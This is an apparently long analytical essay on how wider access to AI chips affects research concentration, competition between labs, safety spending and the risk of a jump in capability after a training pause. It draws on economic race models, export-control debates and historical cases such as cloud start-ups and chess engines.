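Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed found that AI research became more concentrated as GPUs spread. In *The De-democratization of AI*, they treated the sudden usefulness of GPUs after 2012 as a natural experiment. Few people had expected it, so universities and companies had little chance to prepare. If computing power hadn't mattered, the organisations best able to buy it should have gained no particular advantage afterwards.

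Ahmed and Wahed studied papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, a sample that *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) puts at 171,394 papers. They found that large technology firms and elite universities took a growing part in AI research, while hundreds of middle- and lower-ranked universities lost ground. Their machine-learning analysis of the papers' text found evidence that firms and universities diverged partly because of unequal access to computing power. They called this the "compute divide".

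The result is consistent with the history of AlexNet. A cheap gaming card lowered the cost of a first experiment, and AlexNet's success also made it worthwhile to buy GPUs in large numbers. The access and performance effects that Pilz and colleagues describe therefore occurred together, and the performance effect seems to have been stronger in published research.

The study doesn't completely isolate the effect of chips, because organisations with more computing also had advantages in hiring. Large firms could attract researchers with high salaries and interesting data, and elite universities had strong reputations and connections to those firms. The success of elite universities suggests that spending on hardware wasn't the only factor, since they generally had far fewer chips than the companies. A general enthusiasm for corporate research can't easily explain the firms' gains, though, because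 Ahmed and Wahed contrast those gains with earlier studies in which firms were publishing less research.

Shares of papers at leading conferences also leave out much of what wider access makes possible. A university's share could fall even as its researchers did more AI work and students in many other fields began to use the methods. The evidence of concentration is about who leads research and does not show that fewer people were able to use AI.

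### Cloud computing and start-ups

Amazon Web Services began renting out computing power in 2006. Until then, a new internet company usually had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product, because it couldn't easily rent a little and add more as it grew. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied what happened when that initial cost fell in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018).

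The study combines a theoretical model with detailed data on American venture capital firms' investments. It compares investments before and after Amazon launched its cloud service, in industries where cloud computing made starting a company much cheaper and in industries where it did not. A general boom in venture capital should affect both groups, so a larger change in the first group is better evidence of an effect from cheaper computing.

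Investors moved towards what Ewens and colleagues call "spray and pray". They gave a little money to more start-ups, supervised them less closely and abandoned more of them after the first results. *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (2013), an earlier draft by the same economists, adds that young and unproven founders ran many of these companies. The pattern was strongest in industries where technology had reduced the cost of starting up.

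A hypothetical example shows why cheaper trials favour long shots. Suppose an idea has a 2 per cent chance of being worth $10 million and is otherwise worthless, and a small trial will reveal which. The idea's expected value is $200,000, so an investor who paid $1 million for the trial would lose money on average, but the investment becomes attractive if renting servers cuts the cost to $100,000. Fifty such trials would cost $5 million and return $10 million on average, with a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, although most of the companies would still fail.

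Wider access to computing helped some kinds of start-up more than others, since renting a server does little for a company whose main expense is a laboratory or a factory. Ewens and colleagues found a disproportionate rise in innovations that investors could evaluate quickly and cheaply. Complex technologies, whose first experiments cost more and reveal less, became a smaller share of the total, though the number of companies working on them may still have risen.

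Some of the change may have had other causes. Smartphones and social networks also created opportunities for small software companies after 2006, in many of the same industries that benefited from cloud computing. Comparing industries can't easily separate these effects from those of the cloud. The sample also includes only companies that venture capitalists funded, so it leaves out people who used the cloud to start a business without venture capital.

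If the same pattern applies to AI, renting out small numbers of accelerators should lead to many new applications and specialised models before it leads to new rivals to the leading developers. A start-up can adapt an open-weight model with a few rented GPUs and quickly find out whether customers like the result. Frontier models are more like the complex technologies in the study, because even a first convincing test may need a large cluster for weeks.

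### What set the delay

The delay was shortest where computing power was the only important thing missing. When Amazon began renting out servers, start-ups already had programmers, free web software and customers online, so founders could use the service almost immediately. Deep learning researchers also had to wait for better programming tools, data and training methods, much as factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from electric motors. Price was the main obstacle for supercomputers, and the wait lengthened when prices fell more slowly.

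The effect of new AI chips should likewise depend on who receives them. An experienced developer such as Moonshot, which has working software and engineers who know how to train large models, could probably put extra Nvidia chips to use within weeks. A university with the same chips might first need to hire such engineers. Even an experienced developer faces a delay if the new chips come from another company, because its programs may run badly on them. Chinese developers who switch from Nvidia to Huawei have some of the problems that GPU users had before good software existed, though they already know which deep learning methods work.

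A field can also gain participants while a few leaders increase their share of it. The number of petaflop supercomputers went from one to 500 in 11 years, but the fastest machine was further ahead of the slowest at the end than at the beginning. Counting the organisations that have passed some level of computing power is therefore a poor way to tell whether followers are catching up, though it is a better guide to how many can do work that requires only that level.

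### How today's AI chips differ

Sales of consumer products funded much of the progress in the earlier cases. ASCI Red used mass-market components, Roadrunner used an advanced version of the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3, and the AlexNet team used gaming cards. Manufacturers sold these parts, or similar ones, to the general public, which spread the cost of development over many buyers and made the technology hard to restrict. By contrast, the most powerful AI accelerators are mainly for data centres. Large companies buy most of them, often before they are made, so falling production costs do not necessarily lower prices for small buyers.

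This also makes controls on AI chips somewhat easier to maintain than the 1990s limits on computers. Ordinary office computers will not soon overtake an H100 at training AI models, and only a few companies can make comparable chips. Gaming GPUs are the closest consumer substitute, but their limited memory and slower connections make them hard to use for training the largest models.

General-purpose processors are not a full substitute for accelerators either. China's LineShine supercomputer leads the Linpack ranking without any accelerators, and 翁 reports that its builders could not use American GPUs because of export controls. But LineShine comes fourth, with 7.9 exaflops, on a related test that permits lower-precision arithmetic, which is closer to what AI systems use. That is less than half the speed of the leader, America's El Capitan, which has accelerators and reaches 16.7 exaflops.

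Software is further along than it was in the earlier cases. In 2007 nobody knew that GPUs would transform AI, and few programs could use them. Developers now have mature tools for Nvidia chips and many experiments they want to run, so they can usually put new chips to use right away. That should shorten the delay between receiving chips and producing better models, but leaders benefit from this as much as followers do.

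Open-weight models are another difference. In 2005, a laboratory that wanted ASCI Red's performance had to get its own machine. Today, if a developer releases a model's weights, small users can benefit from the developer's computing power without waiting eight or 11 years for the same power to become affordable.

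## Does competition intensify once chips are easier to get?

Competition among the leading AI developers has intensified since 2024, but growing demand for AI probably did more to cause this than easier access to chips. Developers released models faster in 2026 than in the two years before, even though renting chips had become more expensive.

If chips are cheap or easy to rent, competition could intensify because more developers can afford to train a strong model, and some of them will come close to the leader. A company with close rivals gains more by releasing early, because customers can switch while it waits. This gives it a reason to spend less time on safety testing. Two more months of testing would use up a twelfth of a two-year lead but half of a four-month lead.

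### More teams and smaller leads

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, is how much each team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

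Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and that win is now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. The next table shows the chance of disaster under three assumptions about what teams know, with e at 1 and μ at 2.

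| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams don't always raise the risk. If μ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. With more teams, the winner is more likely to be a team capable enough to win without cutting corners on safety.

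When everyone's capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second-best team divided by e. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 means no chance of disaster. In this case, giving chips to a developer far behind the leader changes nothing unless that developer becomes the second-best team.

The table also suggests that secrecy is safer, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms keep developing until they decide to stop for good, and development risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past a certain limit, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may keep going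 until disaster strikes. The conclusions differ because Armstrong and colleagues consider information about how close a rival is, which gives a team a reason to hurry, whereas Fudenberg and Koh consider information that a rival has stopped, which gives a firm a reason to stop too.

### Cheaper chips and spending on safety

Neither of these models includes the price of chips. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, do include it. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

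performance p = B × X_p^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_s and X_p are the amounts of computing that go to safety and performance, and α and β measure how productive computing is in each use. A and B are constants. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If cheaper chips lead a developer to buy c times as much computing for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer buys four times as much. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve by a factor of 1.4. If θ is 1.5, they fall to 0.7 times their original value.

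Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when identical developers respond to one another. Cheaper computing lowers safety if θ is greater than α ÷ β and raises it if θ is smaller. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier AI, so we can't tell which case applies.

A small discount for only one developer can lower safety, but one large enough that rivals can't compete lets the recipient spend freely on precautions. If capability makes safety much harder to achieve, helping the weaker developer is worse than helping the stronger one, because it brings the two closer together. This supports the worry about chip diffusion, since diffusion mostly helps weaker developers. But the model has a fixed set of competitors, so it can't be used to test whether cheap chips attract new ones.

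Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes development faster and riskier. Giving every firm more resources also makes it faster, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can reduce the risk, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda suggesting that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. By this reasoning, a shipment of chips could be safer with an established lab than with a new one.

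### Close rivals and laggards

A follower may also decide that catching up isn't worth the money. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, explain how competition can encourage some firms and discourage others. Each industry in their model has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. More competition means that level firms are less able to keep prices high by colluding. They earn little while they are level, so each gains more by getting ahead. A firm that is behind has less reason to invest, since catching up would only bring it into a price war. The amounts of research they do are

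level firms: n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

follower: √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀

where π is a leader's profit and Δ is the strength of competition, from 0.5 to 1. The copying rate, h, is how fast a follower catches up without doing any research.

With π at 0.5 and h at 0.3, level firms do 59 per cent more research and followers do 37 per cent less when competition goes from its minimum to its maximum. Total innovation follows an upside-down U as competition increases. It rises by about 2 per cent, then falls by about the same amount because strong competition leaves more industries with one firm ahead.

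Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 British firms from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by profit margins and innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited. Innovation peaked near the middle of the range of competition. They found a similar shape when they used changes in competition that came from government policy, such as privatisations. More competitive industries also had a wider gap between the most productive firm and the rest, so even if smaller lags strengthen competition, it may widen the lags again.

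For AI, this suggests that chips should intensify competition most when they bring a follower level with the leader. Chips that still leave the follower well behind may have little effect, especially if falling prices reduce what it could earn by catching up. Distillation resembles a higher copying rate, which in the model keeps firms level more of the time. A leader in the model does no research, because its follower would automatically copy its previous step. Leading AI developers all do research, so the sizes of the model's effects don't apply to them.

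### The number of labs and the size of the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing it devotes to making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them would have earned. In the model, computing doubles every six months, and quadrupling research computing doubles the pace of research.

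A lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard enough. For three racing labs, the required reduction is

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% = 8.25%

The 0.25 per cent is the monthly discount rate, which is what a lab loses by receiving profits a month later. It counts three times because each lab bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates. The 7.5 per cent is the loss from worse odds of winning the prize. A rule that binds all three labs leaves those odds unchanged and covers the whole hazard, so a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough.

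| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three racing labs is an assumption, and the other rows follow from it. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that labs would spend half their computing on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent.

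Each extra lab in the table has as much computing as the existing ones, so the model is closer to followers receiving new chips than to several labs dividing a fixed supply. But a larger prize can have the same effect as another competitor. With three labs, raising the prize from half to three quarters of what the labs stand to gain increases the share of computing they spend on research to 95 per cent, as does adding a fourth lab. Strong demand for AI could therefore intensify a race even if chips were no easier to get.

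Being first may also be worth less than the model assumes. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that rivals quickly copy AI advances and that AI products have few of the network effects that protect a first mover. If arriving early were worth half as much, three labs in Gan's model would take 29 months and the risk would fall to 49 per cent. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points out that firms may even prefer to let a rival go first to learn from its experience.

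### Releases, prices and testing time

By SemiAnalysis's count, leading developers have more than doubled the pace of their releases. If easier access to chips had caused this, rental prices should have been falling over the same period. The price of an H100 did fall earlier, from up to about $8 an hour during the 2023 shortage to around $2 by late 2024, when supply had improved. But Epoch AI reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and it considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

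Chips may still have helped the leaders release models faster, since their own supply kept growing. But the rise in chip rental prices counts against the idea that newcomers forced the pace, because newcomers usually rent. One of the clearest examples of competitive pressure also came from an established company, Google. In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources away from other planned products. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the time.

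Price cuts have followed strong open-weight releases, but not always because chips were plentiful. DeepSeek released its V2 model at a very low price in May 2024, and within weeks ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu cut their prices, sometimes to zero. This price war began about six months after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China. DeepSeek could charge so little because its model was efficient to run, while the larger companies could afford to lose money on AI to attract customers to their other services.

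OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80 per cent in June 2025, five months after DeepSeek-R1 came out. The company attributed the cut to more efficient software, though competition may have affected how much of the saving it passed on. Leading developers don't match the price of every cheaper rival. In July 2026, the typical leading open-weight model was about 15 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90 per cent cheaper, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026).

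There is less evidence on testing time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving some testers days to examine new models, while earlier testers had been given months. People familiar with the tests blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient. Claude Fable 5 was released sooner after training than GPT-4 was, but this is also weak evidence of shorter testing, because the models came from different companies and testing takes up only part of that time. None of this evidence links shorter testing to chips in particular.

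Growing demand is a more likely cause of stronger competition than easier access to chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Such growth makes each month in the lead more valuable and pays for more chips. Competition and computing power would therefore rise together even if chips had no effect on competition.

### Leaders buy the new chips too

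Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. The world's total roughly tripled over the same year, to perhaps 16 million in operation. Everyone else's supply grew from about 4.9 million to 14.3 million, but OpenAI's share of the total still rose from about 8 per cent to 11. By the lag formula used earlier, with methods improving sixfold a year, a follower whose computing triples while the leader's quadruples falls about one month further behind each year.

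Developers that are behind sometimes even rent the chips they already have to the leaders. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The chips were worth more to a company with more customers than it could serve than to a developer trying to catch up. Even without export controls, Chinese developers would have trouble outbidding the leaders, because China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

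Falling costs may not end a shortage, because people use more AI as it gets cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount used. It reports that the largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 but would still not meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply.

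New chips may also be used to serve customers instead of for research, since Anthropic uses a single pool of computing for both, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In that case, neither development cycles nor safety tests get faster.

### Does a large lead make a leader more careful?

A leader that is far ahead has room to slow down, but it may also see a chance to win outright. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a leader that uses its lead to be careful. In one equilibrium, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Extra chips for the follower would presumably shorten that pause. But if the danger is low enough, both firms race regardless of the size of the lead.

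Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps but raised their risk of a setback. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high after the opponent had made one. Participants who were behind took more risks, and those who were ahead generally took fewer. These findings came from exploratory analysis after the experiment's planned hypotheses had failed. The evidence on being ahead was weak, and the participants were playing a game, not running companies.

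The temptation to rush is probably greatest when a lead could become decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even responsible people could cut corners if they worry that a rival will gain such an advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements between countries to limit AI development, treats a lead as time to respond if a rival breaks the agreement. But it also notes that a wider lead could improve the leader's chances in an open race, which would work against this benefit. A policy that keeps chips from followers could therefore make a leader either more patient or more eager to finish.

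### The dispute over selling chips to rivals

Dario Amodei opposes selling advanced chips to China partly because he thinks it makes slowing AI development harder. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026 he said he would prefer a slower pace if competitors slowed down too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". He added that if the United States didn't sell the chips, the race would mainly be between companies like his and Google DeepMind, and he was confident they could reach an understanding.

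That case depends on how much time the controls gain. The 600,000 H200s that Beijing held back would have increased Chinese companies' computing by about 18 per cent, based on the earlier rough estimate. The lag formula implies that they would have shortened China's lag by only 0.6 to 1.1 months, less than the six-week delay that Amodei announced in November. Sales large enough to triple China's computing would shorten the lag by four to seven months, most of the lag that Epoch AI has measured. The case is therefore much stronger against large and continuing sales than against a single shipment.

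It also depends on American companies using the time to slow down. In Gan's model, three labs race without any foreign competitor, and if one of them cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the risk falls only from 75 per cent to 57 per cent. Six American companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026, but it sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Amodei has also made an argument that is hard to reconcile with this one. In January 2025 he wrote that a temporary American lead might become lasting, because AI systems can help to build better ones. If other companies believe that, they have a strong reason not to slow down.

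Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that American companies should compete for Chinese customers. He says developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software help to keep American technology the world's standard, while export controls push them towards Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent.

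Huang's argument is strongest if each Nvidia chip replaces a Chinese one, because China's total computing power would change little and its programmers would keep using Nvidia's software. But Chinese factories are nearly at capacity, so for now Nvidia's chips would mostly add to China's supply and help its developers catch up. If the factories expand, Nvidia's sales would help those developers less and keep more customers from Huawei. Either way, Beijing can refuse the chips, as it did with the H200s, whenever it thinks China is becoming too dependent on them.

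While chips are scarce, selling them to China may also leave fewer for American buyers, if the chips sold there need the same factories or memory as those sold in the United States. This would slow the leaders as well as speed up the followers. Both men have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia earns money from each sale and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers.

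## If chips pile up unused, does capability jump when they are put to work?

After a pause in training, AI would probably advance faster than before for a while, but developers would recover only part of the lost time. The evidence is thin, because there is no clear example of such a jump in any other technology, and estimates of its size come from models whose inputs are guesses.

The worry is a training overhang. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for two years while factories keep making chips. If developers' computing power doubles every six months, they will have 16 times as much when the ban ends, and they could go straight to a much larger training run. Without the ban, they would have trained several models of intermediate size first. Safety researchers would have had months to study each one, and governments and businesses would have had more time to adapt. Someone who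 expects a jump like this might oppose a pause even if they consider AI very dangerous.

Companies would keep using their chips during a ban on training, because they could still run their existing models and customers already want more computing than they can supply. When the ban ended, developers would have to take chips away from paying customers to train new models. That would make a jump in capability more expensive, though a company that feared being overtaken might still divert the chips.

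### What a jump would require

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), by Zach Stein-Perlman, sets out where people disagree. For capability to jump, either the restriction must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it, and developers must then be able to catch up quickly.

Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of how AI developers catch up after a pause. In one, they return to the level they would have reached without the pause. In the other, they resume progress at the old rate, so a two-year pause delays them by two years. The truth is probably somewhere in between. One way to judge which model is closer is to compare a 10²⁸-FLOP AI system trained today with one trained in a few years. If today's system would be nearly as good, chips are the main constraint, and developers could recover most of the lost progress after a pause. If it would be much worse, developers also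 need better methods, data and engineering, which extra chips can't replace.

The main argument against full catch-up is that developers learn from each generation of models. A 10²⁸-FLOP run goes better if the company did a 10²⁷-FLOP run the year before. Each new model also brings in money for more chips, attracts researchers, produces training data and helps with research. A pause interrupts all of this. The argument has become stronger since 2023 because AI now does much more of the research, and during a pause researchers would have only existing models to help them.

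The way a restriction ends also matters. A limit on training could expire on a fixed date, be struck down in court or be abandoned when a rival country reveals an impressive system. Officials could avoid a sudden release by raising the limit in small steps or replacing it with safety tests. A policy that makes chips more expensive or slows the spread of ideas creates no overhang, because developers have no stockpile to use when it ends. Export controls are mostly of this kind, although a stockpile can build up just outside the border, as it did when 600,000 H200s waited in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval.

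Opponents of a pause may fear both that progress would jump afterwards and that the leader would lose its lead. Stein-Perlman points out that progress would jump only to the extent that the leader could return to its old path, and to that same extent it would regain its lead.

Even a partial jump could do harm if it came at a bad time. Time is most useful to safety researchers shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, because they then have powerful models to study. An early pause followed by a rush would give them more time early on but less in this later period, when they could use it better.

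### Pauses in other technologies

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical cases of overhang and found no good ones. Heninger went through several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for a steady trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, and the later growth had to come from an input that had kept improving during the pause, as chips might for AI.

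The closest match was the land speed record, which made little progress between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War moved engineering effort elsewhere, but it also produced jet engines, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. Speeds then rose quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend, before progress paused again. Little money was at stake, however, and in a more important field someone might have fitted a jet engine earlier and avoided the jump.

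Optical cables fit the pattern better, since their capacity stalled and then caught up with the trend. But the delay came from the technology itself, because the next design needed three changes at once. Heninger also considered Prohibition, the United States' ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, during which industrial methods improved. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol suddenly became cheaper to make, though Heninger could not find usable cost data.

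Heninger suggests several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. After a halt to experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, scientists returned to work under strict guidelines. Investors and researchers leave a banned field, and the researchers are slow to come back. A pause can also reduce demand for the input the field relies on, so that the input stops improving. This last reason is weaker for AI now than it was in 2023, because companies need so many chips to serve customers that a ban on training would still leave plenty of demand for chips.

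The lack of examples is also weaker evidence than it seems, because AI may differ from the other technologies in what limits its progress. A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

In the LessWrong comments on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, another reader proposed a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty restricted battleship building between the world wars, while aircraft kept improving. By the reader's count, American aircraft carrier strength then grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger replied that the available figures for total naval tonnage were unreliable and that the size of a navy depends mainly on the international situation. That seems right, since the United States would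 have built many ships for a war with Japan even without the treaty. The treaty may be a better guide to how a pause on AI would end, since Britain exploited a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships and Japan eventually left.

Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause than catch up quickly. The evidence for this is weak, because Heninger found so few cases in which an outside event stopped a technology while its most important input kept improving rapidly.

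### New chess programs on old computers

Chess provides evidence about an algorithmic overhang, in which the hardware exists but the software to use it well does not. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how well Stockfish 8, a much later program, would play on computers of that period.

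Hippke ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish, older programs and slower versions of Stockfish, simulating slower machines by limiting the number of positions it could examine. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 million instructions per second, and a 1994 Intel 486 desktop could run 70 million. An ordinary computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him, if anyone had known how to write the program. Hippke estimates that the overhang was at most a little over ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. A 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives Stockfish a rating of about 3,000 on a typical 1997 computer, enough to score about 70 per cent against a player with Kasparov's rating.

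The result was weaker for neural networks. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000, and some networks would not run on old machines. Modern AI models are neural networks too, so future methods may get less out of today's chips than the Stockfish result suggests.

These tests show that old hardware can have a lot of unused potential, but they don't show that capability jumps when someone learns to use it. Chess programs improved gradually over more than two decades. Stockfish's developers also tested their changes by playing huge numbers of games on modern computers. Developing the program took far more computing power than running it does, so a programmer in 1994 could not simply have exploited the overhang.

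### How much lost time would developers recover?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what happens if development pauses, using the same 18-month AI Futures Project scenario as the earlier model of racing labs. In that scenario, compute growth alone doubles the pace of research every year, and more capable models speed it up further.

Suppose a lab stops all capability research for d months at the start, then resumes with the same share of its larger stock of compute. Gan's equations imply that it finishes after t months in total, where

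2^(t/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(d/12) − 1

| Length of pause | Time needed after the pause | Overall delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | – |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

After a one-year pause, the lab recovers almost seven of the 12 months. A three-year pause delays the final AI by nearly two years, but the lab then makes 18 months' worth of progress in under four months.

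The last row is probably too extreme. The formula assumes that the lab can use all its new chips at once and that chip production grows just as fast during the pause. It also sets no minimum time for a training run or an evaluation, although DeepSeek-V3's main run alone took about two months. The row could instead be not extreme enough if researchers keep finding better methods on a small scale while large training runs are banned.

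A lab could also use its extra chips for safety research or customers instead of going faster. After a one-year pause it has four times as much compute, so it can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. A rule that limited research compute after a pause could prevent the jump, as long as competitors followed it too.

### Does a rush cancel out the benefit of waiting?

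In Gan's model, faster progress after a pause can reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Some of the risk comes from using a powerful model and builds up every month. The rest comes from moving to a more capable model and depends on how far capability rises. A lab that pauses while its model is fairly harmless, then moves quickly through the dangerous levels, spends fewer months at those levels.

Gan measures total danger as cumulative hazard, H, which makes the probability of catastrophe 1 − e^(−H). A one-year pause at the start adds 0.03 to H while the lab waits but removes 0.20 afterwards, so the probability falls 4.7 percentage points, from 75 per cent to about 70, even if safety research achieves nothing. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are far lower, at 5 to 10 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

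The effect reverses if the pause begins after month 12.8. The lab would then be waiting with an already dangerous model in use, and would save too little time later to make up for it.

A pause can also increase the risk if hurrying is itself dangerous. Gan assumes that the monthly danger from moving to better models rises in proportion to speed. Doubling the speed then doubles the monthly danger but halves the time, so the total stays the same. If the monthly danger instead rose with the square of the speed, because hurried testers miss more problems, doubling the speed would double the total. After a one-year pause, the lab moves at least 35 per cent faster at every level than it would have without the pause, which would then add at least 0.24 to H. That is more than the net saving of 0.17, so the pause would increase the risk. Nobody has measured how danger depends on speed, but the squared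 relationship seems more realistic for very fast progress, because finding and fixing problems takes time.

Useful safety research would matter much more than either effect. If a lab spends an early one-year pause on safety research that is as productive as Gan assumes, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 20 per cent. Gan chose the productivity figure to match one of the AI Futures Project's judgements, so this result, too, is only an illustration.

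Nick Bostrom, in 2026 work cited by Gan, lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. He also argues that a later pause can be worth more than an early one, since stronger models may make safety research more productive. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and that half of what researchers learn early becomes obsolete. The best time to begin a one-year pause is then month 9, but the lab gains only about three percentage points by waiting. The calculation assumes the lab returns to its original schedule after the pause, so it leaves out the danger of a rush.

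### What happens if a rival keeps going?

*Agreements Have a Clock*, also by Gan, considers a leader that stops while a follower continues. The follower's capability, F_B, grows at the rate

dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

where F is the leader's capability and δ is the speed of knowledge diffusion. The follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so it brings in less and less as the follower gets closer.

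In the main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because the follower eventually has little left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are inputs from an AI Futures Project scenario, not estimates. Gan chose the follower's research speed and the diffusion rate to match them, and the resulting values imply that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. In a simpler version with constant research speed, a four-month lag would raise that share to 94 per cent, and an eight-month lag would lower it to 58 per cent.

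Now suppose both countries agree to pause but the follower secretly resumes. The capability gap is the same as when the pause began, but the follower has more chips. The table shows how long the follower would need to catch up with different amounts of compute if it starts six months behind. The compute shares follow from Gan's research speeds and an elasticity of one half.

| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Resumes at once | Resumes after one year | Resumes after two years |
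|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (main scenario) | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
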